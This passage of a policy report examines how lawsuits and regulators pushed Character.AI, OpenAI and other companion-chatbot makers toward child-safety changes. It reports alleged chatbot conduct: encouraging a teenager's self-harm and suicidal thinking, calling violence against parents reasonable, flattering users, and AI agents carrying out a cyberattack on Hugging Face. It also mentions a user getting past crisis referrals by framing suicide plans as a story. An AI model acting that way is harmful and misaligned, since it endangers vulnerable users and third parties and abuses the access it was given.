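Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, about eight months after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired them that year. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) values Google's deal with the company at $2.7 billion. Suing Google meant at least one defendant could pay a large award. Patients harmed by jaw implants had sued DuPont for the same reason.

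On the day of the suit, Character.AI announced limits on sexual dialogue with minors, a clearer disclaimer that its characters aren't real people, and a notice for users who had spent an hour on the app. The disclaimer and the notice didn't change the characters' replies.

Two families in Texas sued Character.AI on 9 December 2024. Nolan reported that they alleged a chatbot had told one child to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. Three days later, Character.AI announced a separate version of its model for users under 18, with tighter limits on romantic and other sensitive content. This was a more serious change than a disclaimer because it altered the chatbot's replies.

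Character.AI said it had been developing the new model for about a month. If so, the work started after Garcia's suit but before the Texas one, so Garcia's is the likelier cause. The Texas attorney general announced an investigation of the company on the same day the company announced the new model, too late to have prompted the work.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' replies as speech, but Conway was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage. She also held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. Under that distinction, a company could be liable for failing to check users' ages, but probably not for a character's opinions.

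The ruling let claims about defective design go ahead, which gave Character.AI a stronger reason to change the app itself, because a warning is a weak defence to such claims. But Judge Conway had not found the app defective, and her decision did not bind other judges. The company made its next major change five months later, when the FTC, members of Congress and several news organisations were also pressing it.

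Character.AI phased out open-ended chat for minors, first limiting under-18s to two hours a day and then reducing the limit until a full block took effect on 25 November 2025. Meetali Jain, the plaintiffs' lawyer, objected that the company had not changed the design features that make users emotionally dependent, which affect adults too. The lawsuits had attacked that design, and it remained in place for adults.

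In January 2026, the defendants told the court that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and families in other states, and they completed the settlement in October. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Character.AI promised to keep the block or only to pay the families. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could decide whether Conway was right to treat the app as a product.

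### How far the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it told the court that it could not support the business because of its high costs, potential liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators.

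Character.AI's costs alone would probably have bankrupted it. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company itself said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. The case is therefore poor evidence that liability destroys AI start-ups.

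Character.AI's bankruptcy is better evidence of what happens when a defendant cannot pay a judgment. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million, and that Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The jury's award against Tesla was more than four times the two offers combined. People with unpaid injury claims are also usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, so they may recover very little.

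The sale also tests whether the block on minors will last. Two days after the filing, state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). This was an unusual form of public enforcement, since the states were trying to attach safety terms to a sale they had not brought about.

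The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia have had little success so far with the nine conditions they set for any buyer of Character.AI and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of the nine in the standard contract that the company drew up for bidders. The judge had already indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the rules for the sale. He could still impose conditions when he considers the sale itself, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

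Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of under-18 users. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the states had cited 2.1 million American accounts whose holders said they were under 18. Leaving these accounts out of the sale excludes minors who gave their real age but not those who lied about it. The buyer has promised to maintain the app's safety standards, but Character.AI's announcement did not say whether the buyer must keep the block for new users.

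### OpenAI's changes

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in April. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant over several months and encouraged his suicidal thinking.

The same day, OpenAI published a post admitting that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promising parental controls. It said it had planned to write more after its next major update, but that recent cases of users in crisis had persuaded it to do so sooner. This is unusually direct evidence that outside events changed the company's timetable, but OpenAI did not say whether the deciding factor was the harm itself, the news coverage or the lawsuit.

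In its formal response that November, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If so, repeated referrals did not prevent his death.

OpenAI launched the parental controls on 29 September 2025. Its next safeguard, age prediction, arrived in January 2026 and, unlike the parental controls, applies by default. Software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as their stated age and the times of day when the account is active. Users it takes for minors or can't classify with confidence get stricter limits on content, but teenagers it mistakes for adults don't. Adults who are restricted by mistake can prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

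The Raines' pending lawsuit over a teenager's death evidently did not deter OpenAI from also planning to loosen some limits on ChatGPT. In October 2025, seven weeks after they sued, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and now planned to relax some of the limits for adults.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Two months later the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter guardrails and parental controls. Two months is a short time to build all that, so OpenAI had probably started work on it before Florida sued. Dozens of private plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Any of those cases could have influenced the company.

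### The claim that safety promises were false

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states coordinated the suits closely. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints.

The states' main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states call several of OpenAI's reassurances a façade, including the rating of its app as suitable from the age of 12 or 13 and a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not fulfil. The states also say some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to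 get around.

The Raines have to show that ChatGPT helped cause their son's death, which is the hardest part of a private suit like theirs. A state suing over deception generally has to show only that the company made a misleading claim that mattered to consumers, even if no user was harmed. The penalty can also be much larger, because it depends on how many people the claim reached. At the $5,000 per violation that New Mexico's jury set for Meta, a company that misled 100,000 teenagers would owe $500 million.

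The weakness of the claim is that a company can stop deceiving people without making its product safer. Suppose OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and a court finds this false. OpenAI could improve the product until the statement is true, or it could withdraw the statement. Withdrawing it is far cheaper but helps only the parents who notice the change. Whether the state suits lead to substantive fixes therefore depends largely on the injunctive terms the states obtain, as it did with Meta.

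OpenAI told the eight states that it had already built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack, and listed parental controls, break reminders and versions of its models suited to users' ages. The company is using these safeguards as evidence of care, much as the employers in Edelman's research used their anti-discrimination policies. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on policies covering the whole industry and "not just one company".

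More government suits have followed. The Texas attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman over harmful advice and features allegedly addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued on 16 November 2026 over a cyberattack that OpenAI's experimental AI agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes a similar argument about promises, alleging that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control. It also seeks abatement, the remedy for a public nuisance, which is the theory that succeeded against Meta in New Mexico.

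The state suits are probably a long way from trial. Much of the first three months of Florida's case went to deciding which court should hear it, until a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

### Which pressures came before each change

The table lists the main changes and the pressures that preceded them. The dates are those of the announcements, because a company has decided on a change by the time it announces it.

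| Change | Lawsuits already filed | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI limits sexual dialogue with minors, October 2024 | Garcia, the same day | Setzer's death |
| Character.AI's separate model for minors, December 2024 | Garcia; two Texas families | News coverage of Setzer's death |
| Character.AI's block on open-ended chat for minors, October 2025 | Garcia and several others | FTC inquiry, Senate bill, California's new companion-chatbot law, legal notices from Australia, press investigations |
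| OpenAI's parental controls, August 2025 | Raine, the same day; Garcia, against a rival | Letter from 44 attorneys general the day before |
| OpenAI's age prediction, September 2025 | Raine | FTC inquiry; Senate hearing the same day |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Florida and many private plaintiffs | Verdicts against Meta |

The evidence that a lawsuit prompted a change is strongest for Character.AI's separate model, which the company apparently began work on soon after Garcia sued and before other official pressures built up. Even then, the suit's effect is hard to separate from that of Setzer's death and the news coverage of it, because journalists were writing about the app in large part due to Garcia's complaint.

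It is harder to tell what prompted OpenAI's parental controls. The FTC's inquiry can't have prompted OpenAI's promise to introduce them, because it began on 11 September 2025, about two weeks after the promise. The Raines' suit doesn't easily explain the promise either, because the promise came on the same day as the suit and only a day after the attorneys general sent their letter. It's more likely that OpenAI already had the controls in mind and that the suit hastened them or made them harder to drop. The earlier litigation against Character.AI may also have influenced the plan.

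OpenAI introduced break reminders, one of the protections it listed in its reply to the states, at the beginning of August 2025, before the inquiry and three weeks before the Raines sued. In April 2025, it had also withdrawn an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users had noticed the change at once and posted examples online, and no court or regulator had ordered the withdrawal. The episode supports Polinsky and Shavell's view that customers can discipline a company, but only for a fault that millions of people can see.

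Press coverage had clear effects on a smaller scale. Nolan described how the Bureau of Investigative Journalism flagged several Character.AI chatbots, including one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. Character.AI later took down several of the flagged chatbots. The coverage fairly plainly prompted these removals, but they did not stop users from making new characters.

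Character.AI may also have blocked minors from chatting to save money. If under-18s were about 10% of users and accounted for the same share of computing and revenue, serving them cost about $1 million a month in 2025 and brought in at most about $530,000 a month, even when total revenue was at its peak. The real figures may be quite different, since teenagers might chat for longer than adults, and some continued to use the app's other features. But the block did not prevent advertising revenue from rising from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month over 13 months, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

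The company had served minors at a loss for years, so the losses alone don't explain why it blocked them in October 2025. But blocking them cost the company little, which helps explain why moderate pressure could achieve such a large change. The same pressure might fail at a company that profits from teenagers or hopes to keep them as customers when they grow up.

The companies' own explanations are limited evidence of why they made changes. Character.AI credited regulators and news reports for the block while it was still defending lawsuits. A year later, when it was bankrupt and explaining its losses to a court, it mentioned potential liabilities from litigation as well as its dealings with regulators. It had reasons to play down the lawsuits in 2025 and to emphasise them in 2026. Internal emails would be more reliable than either statement, but the parties settled before a trial could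 make them public.

### Rivals outside the wrongful-death suits

If lawsuits cause safety changes, companies that nobody has sued should change less. Meta is the most useful comparison, because the prominent suits over deaths in 2025 were against Character.AI and OpenAI. In August 2025 Reuters published internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Nolan that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. In October it announced controls that would let parents block AI characters and see summaries of what their teenagers discussed with the chatbots.

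Meta went further in January 2026 and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version. It reached roughly the same point as Character.AI within three months of that company, without facing a comparable wrongful-death suit over its chatbots. That weakens the claim that such a suit is necessary. But Meta was under other legal pressure. It was about to go on trial in New Mexico and was one of the seven companies in the FTC inquiry. Its lawyers had also had more than a year to study Garcia's case. Galasso and Luo found that litigation against one device maker slowed its competitors too, so we can't assume that a lawsuit has no effect on the defendant's rivals.

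Anthropic limited its chatbot, Claude, to adults before Garcia sued. The rule appears in its terms of use, which a teenager can ignore, but it shows that a company can adopt a minimum age without being sued. Anthropic also had less to lose from an age limit than Character.AI, whose product appealed to teenagers from the start. The prospect of similar claims did not deter Elon Musk's company xAI from launching a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025, two months after Conway's ruling.

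Business models explain these differences at least as much as lawsuits do. The comparison can't show how much difference a lawsuit makes, but it suggests that companies sometimes act without being sued and that one well-publicised suit isn't enough to change a whole industry's behaviour.

### What the courts have yet to decide

As of late October 2026, no court appears to have returned a verdict against a chatbot maker for a death or injury. Companies have been responding to the possibility of losing, and nobody can yet estimate how much they would have to pay. That uncertainty could make them more careful than the eventual awards would justify, as Garber and Adams suspected of car makers. But if the first few juries find for the defendants, or award sums as small as the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube, companies will have much less reason to fear lawsuits.

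Judges may also narrow the claims before a jury hears them. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument, companies will have little reason to fear lawsuits over injuries to people who never used their products, although even Polinsky and Shavell saw a case for liability for such injuries.

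A first verdict may come from California, where the courts are handling many of the private cases against OpenAI together. Tech Justice Law (2026), which Jain directs, filed more suits there in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Hearing the cases together should spare each family the cost of getting the same documents separately. It also gives OpenAI a reason to settle them all at once, and the public could then learn as little about the terms as it did when Character.AI settled.

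Unlike all of these lawsuits, one discourages companies from supporting caution. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under competition law. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs may well fail, because publicly supporting caution is quite different from secretly agreeing to restrict supply.

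The suit could still discourage useful cooperation. Suppose several companies wanted to stop offering companion chatbots to minors but feared losing users to one another. They could agree to stop together, but a cautious lawyer would now advise against discussing it. Each company could still act alone, as Character.AI did, but it would risk losing its teenage users to a competitor. If a law bound all of them, they would not need an agreement.

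## What chatbot companies changed after regulators acted

On 16 October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent compulsory notices to the companion-chatbot companies Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, asking how each had protected children between July and September. Their answers, published in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, describe the companies' safety work in unusual detail.

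### What the Australian notices revealed

None of the four companies had robust age checks. They relied on app-store ratings or on the age a user typed at sign-up. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, and Nomi had seven employees in total. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, 11 of them contract moderators, and Chai had the equivalent of 6.5.

eSafety also found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when their messages mentioned self-harm. The finding is less certain for Chai, which told the regulator that it passed such messages to a separate AI model that provided "resources and de-escalation". eSafety ran no technical tests, so its report can't settle what a distressed Chai user would have seen.

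The companies often didn't know how well their own filters worked. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its tools, and Nomi had stopped recording them for some. Chai could only say whether its error rates were high, medium or low.

The numbers the companies did have can be misleading. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm in the three months, and Nomi confirmed two. Chub AI had no breaches to count because its terms of service didn't mention self-harm. A regulator that ranked the companies by confirmed breaches would have rated Chub AI best because it had no rule on self-harm.

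eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. About 8% had used a companion app, which implies roughly 200,000 children nationally. Character.AI had reached 5% of children, Chai 1%, and the other two less than 1% each, so changes at Character.AI matter most. But many more children use general assistants, and 54% of those who had used any kind of chatbot had used it for purposes such as advice or talking about their feelings. The notices did not cover general assistants.

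### What the four companies changed

The table lists the main changes since the notices, along with Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia.

| Company | Change | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s, with age checks in Australia | In force since early 2026 | Depends on how accurate the age checks are |
| Character.AI | Software to detect distress from the tone of a conversation | In development when it answered | No results yet |
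| Chai | No free chat in Australia | In force by 8 March 2026 | Paying is not proof of age |
| Nomi | Hidden instruction to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm | In force, by its own account | Nobody outside has tested it |
| Nomi | Further age checks | Promised | No date given |
| Chub AI | Whole service blocked in Australia | In force since 1 October 2025 | A virtual private network gets round it |

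The changes in force all apply by default, so they cover users who never open the settings. They are less certain to protect the users most at risk, because a determined teenager can fool an age check or use a parent's card. Before Chub AI withdrew, it showed Australians who searched for some characters a message that ended "Please use a VPN", suggesting a way around its own restrictions.

None of the changes passes the measurement test, because eSafety did not measure how the chatbots behaved before or after the changes. Blocking an app prevents harm on that app, but some of its users will have moved to other apps.

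The effect of the notices themselves is also doubtful. eSafety lists Chub AI's withdrawal among the changes since the companies received the notices, but according to its own findings, Chub AI withdrew on 1 October, 15 days before eSafety sent them. Earlier contact with the regulator may have prompted the withdrawal. Character.AI's ban on chat for minors applied worldwide and had several possible causes, including American lawsuits. The company announced age checks along with the ban, so Australia may have affected only the timing of the checks.

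Judging by the dates, binding rules seem to have influenced Chai more than the questions did. New Australian codes for age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026, and Chai reported that it offered no free access in Australia as of the day before. Under the codes, a companion chatbot must either be unable to generate sexually explicit material or check users' ages, and it must also provide crisis information. A company that disobeys a direction to comply faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

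The codes also make the changes more likely to last, because a company that reversed them would risk a penalty. In the United States, by contrast, Character.AI's limits on minors are voluntary. State attorneys general warned in the company's bankruptcy case that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

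Australia has since gone further. Its parliament passed a digital duty of care on 25 November 2026 (Children of the Digital Age, *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm*, 2026). In October the lower house had amended the bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and foster a child's dependence in place of human relationships. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) notes that a chatbot must do both to break the rule, so a warm manner alone would not be enough. The amendment targets the design feature that critics said Character.AI had left in place, although emotional dependence is much harder to measure than age.

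### Replika in Italy

Italy acted earlier than Australia and used privacy law. In February 2023, its data-protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that makes the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that the app had no real age check and gave replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people. Luka withdrew Replika from Italy.

In the same month, the company cut off sexual role-play for Replika users everywhere. This substantial change came without warning for adults who regarded their chatbot as a partner. Many protested, and in March the company let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Italian order contributed to the restriction. For existing users, the change failed the duration test within about two months.

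Italy's authority agreed in June 2023 to lift its order if Luka met certain conditions, including better protection for minors. Luka added screens to Replika that asked users their age. In April 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million for breaching European privacy law and found that the age checks were still deficient. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) therefore treats age verification as the most immediate compliance test for companion apps.

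The order took effect within days because the regulator did not have to prove that Replika had injured anyone. The fine came 26 months later. By then Replika had added a visible safeguard, which the regulator checked and judged not to work properly. eSafety, by contrast, did not check the answers it received.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they tested the safety of their companion chatbots and limited children's use of them. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. They had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

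The 45-day deadline for answering the FTC's orders passed in late October, around the time that Character.AI announced its ban on chat for minors. Having to explain their products to a regulator may have made managers pay more attention to safety, but outsiders cannot check this because the companies' answers are not public. The FTC does not appear to have published a report or brought a case as a result of the orders.

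Studies of this kind normally take a long time to produce published findings. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings almost four years later. A chatbot company may replace its model several times in that period. eSafety published its findings within months and named each company and its failings, so parents and plaintiffs' lawyers can already use that information.

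The FTC has since opened a different investigation. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays reports that the agency began looking for unfair or deceptive conduct in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported formal demands in October. Unlike the 2025 study, this investigation could lead to penalties, but it seems to concern the safety of the most advanced models more than children's use of companions.

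### The first laws in California and New York

New York became the first US state to regulate AI companions when its law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours in a long one. The state attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that individuals cannot sue under the law.

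A company that broke New York's law for a whole year would owe at most about $5.5 million, roughly what Character.AI earned in its best month. A penalty that size would probably ruin a company with seven employees, such as Nomi, but it would barely affect Google.

California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

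- tell the user that the chatbot is an AI
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The protection for minors is weaker because the duties apply only to users the company knows are minors. A company that accepts whatever birth date a user enters knows of fewer minors than one that verifies ages, so it owes these duties to fewer people.

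Both laws also require less than the largest companies were already doing. Character.AI already notified users after an hour, OpenAI had break reminders, and both referred users to crisis services. As with the mattress standard, which most mattresses already met, the laws can therefore improve safety mainly at smaller companies. That could still be worthwhile, since three of the four companies eSafety examined appeared to lack the crisis referrals that both states now require.

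It is unclear how much a referral helps, and a company could comply with the two laws and still fail a user. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) criticises them for covering only expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and missing distress that emerges indirectly over many messages. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a user who got past such referrals by presenting his suicide plans as a story.

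There is little evidence of compliance so far. New York's attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty under the law, and no court seems to have decided a case under SB 243. Companies' first annual reports to California, due in July 2027, must state how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish the figures. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, that the software detected more of them, or that more people used the app. The reports won't show what the chatbot did after the referral or what happened to the user.

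### Adam's Law and other states

California replaced its rules for minors before the first reports were due. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains the new statute, SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

Adam's Law requires companies to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections designed for minors, so a company can't avoid providing those protections by not knowing who is a minor. The state's proposed social media regulations, which Eichen and Leong expect to set the standard for chatbots on the web, would not let companies rely on self-declared ages. Within apps, companies will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system.

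A company that lets minors use its chatbot must turn off persistent memory for them by default. This is a bigger change than a reminder, because a companion that can't remember earlier conversations is less able to sustain a relationship. The company must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, which partly addresses safeguards that fail when the model changes. If the company detects a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

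A company that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of these duties. It needs only the age check and a published description of how it complies. Many companies may find excluding minors cheaper than building a safer product for teenagers, so the law could produce more bans like Character.AI's.

Adam's Law also requires independent audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The auditor therefore risks more than the assessors who approved Google's and Facebook's privacy programmes did. But the audit checks whether the company has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and does not measure harm to children.

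The legislature weakened these provisions before passing them. CalMatters (2026) reproduces official summaries of successive drafts. One version would have made companies ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. Under earlier drafts, the attorney general would have received every audit and published an annual report on them. The enacted version's summary includes neither the general duty nor the annual report. The attorney general can now obtain an audit only for cause and must keep it confidential, so parents may never learn what the auditors find, as with the Meta settlement.

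Other states are writing their own rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. By June, 11 states had passed such laws, according to Captain Compliance's *Chatbot State Laws*. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* reports that Connecticut's law took effect on 1 October and requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal thoughts. Colorado's law requires companies to estimate users' ages for any publicly available conversational AI, so it covers general assistants as well as companions.

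New York has passed a second, stricter law. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the law requires that every user get the child's version of a chatbot until confirmed to be an adult. He argues that the law's definition can also cover general assistants.

Companies have tried to shape these laws. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly backed a California ballot measure to protect users under 18, which critics saw as a way to prevent stricter rules. Seven months after that article, California had Adam's Law anyway. The measure may have helped shape the law's contents or made no difference.

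### Federal efforts to override state laws

Technology companies and some politicians object to having different rules in every state. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

In December 2025, President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's and New York's laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

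The order called for a proposed federal law that would override many state AI rules but not those on child safety. The framework that the White House published in March 2026 gave states less assurance. It would preserve their general laws protecting children, but it is unclear whether laws written specifically for chatbots would survive. Congress does not appear to have passed a law on the subject, and states have continued to legislate.

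The same order told the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deception applies to AI. In July 2026, the agency proposed that developers are probably being deceptive if they steer a chatbot's answers towards goals other than accuracy without disclosing those goals. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the First Amendment protects such choices. A broad reading of the proposal could affect child safety, although that isn't its subject, because a chatbot that declines to describe a suicide method withholds accurate information for the sake of another goal. A developer could avoid the problem by disclosing that goal, so the proposal is unlikely to prevent such safeguards.

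Federal preemption would do the most damage if it removed state rules without adding a federal one, because chatbots go through no federal review, unlike the medical devices that the Supreme Court shielded from lawsuits. But a federal law with strict tests could protect more people than a patchwork of state laws.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its main rule for ordinary chatbots, in Article 50, requires companies to tell users they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The rule began to apply on 2 August 2026, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

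Requiring a companion app to tell users that its chatbot is an AI is a small demand. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of such apps, questions whether one notice is enough when the product's design and business model encourage frequent, intimate conversation. Users who grow attached to a chatbot usually know that it isn't human. Character.AI already displayed a disclaimer when Sewell Setzer's mother sued.

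The Act also bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting their age or disability. The ban has applied since February 2025 and could cover the worst companion apps, but a regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the actual or likely harm. In May 2026, *Playing Games with My Heart* described the Act as not yet enforced, and no regulator appears to have fined a companion app under the Act since then. Italy fined Replika under older privacy law.

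High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, face much heavier duties, including risk management and human oversight. These were due to start in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay has little immediate effect on companion chatbots, because the Act doesn't list them as high-risk. *Playing Games with My Heart* recommends adding them to the list and requiring a safety assessment before sale.

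Britain's Online Safety Act applies to some generative AI services, but *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* reports that general assistants have so far fallen outside its definitions.

### When breaking a rule helps a plaintiff

Some of these rules also give injured people a better chance in court. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can seek an injunction and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A company that loses must also pay the plaintiff's legal fees. Plaintiffs have to prove that the company broke the statute and that this injured them, but not that the chatbot was defective.

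The size of these claims depends on what counts as one violation, which the statute doesn't define. Suppose a teenager should have received 50 break reminders and got none. The minimum damages would be $50,000 if each missed reminder is a violation, but $1,000 if the whole failure is a single violation. The first reading would make lawsuits worthwhile for lawyers even when the injury is hard to value. But the teenager would still have to show that the missing reminders caused an injury, which could be difficult.

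SB 243 also states that its duties add to those under other laws, so a company that displays every required notice can't claim that the statute exempts it from a negligence or product-liability suit. It may still present its compliance to a jury as evidence of care.

Adam's Law allows lawsuits by public prosecutors and by children who suffer actual harm. A draft would have let families seek punitive damages, but the summary of the enacted version doesn't mention them. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's first law, so a company that breaks it is less likely to face enforcement if that office is busy with other cases.

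Some campaigners also want statutes to strengthen ordinary lawsuits. Bloomberg Government described a model bill, endorsed by more than 70 organisations, that would classify chatbots as products and set liability standards. The bill would settle whether chatbots are products, which Judge Conway's ruling in Garcia's case left open for other courts.

The EU combines regulation and lawsuits more systematically. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own laws, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so chatbot users won't have to argue about whether an app is one. It also makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm.

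Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The company can try to prove otherwise. A similar presumption applies if the company fails to hand over relevant court-ordered evidence. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely.

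Suppose a country required companion apps to pass a test for dangerous replies about suicide, and an app on sale there had failed it. If a user died and the family sued, the court would start by presuming that the app was defective. The family would still need to link the defect to the death, though the court could presume that too if the death was typical of such a defect. In the worked example on liability, the firm made the real fix only when more than 38% of victims won. A presumption like this would raise that share, and a developer would have to pass the test to avoid it.

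The presumption is much less useful if the only mandatory rule is to tell users that they are talking to an AI. A company can comply by displaying a line of text. If it doesn't comply, a court may still decide that the rule exists to prevent deception rather than suicide, in which case the presumption doesn't apply. European claimants will then have to prove the defect or rely on the directive's other presumptions.

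## Outside tests of whether the chatbot fixes work

To prove a defect, a claimant needs evidence of how the chatbot behaves, and the same kind of evidence shows whether a company's fix has worked. Researchers and campaign groups have gathered a fair amount of this evidence since late 2025, mostly by posing as users and scoring the replies.

### Can the chatbot tell who is a child?

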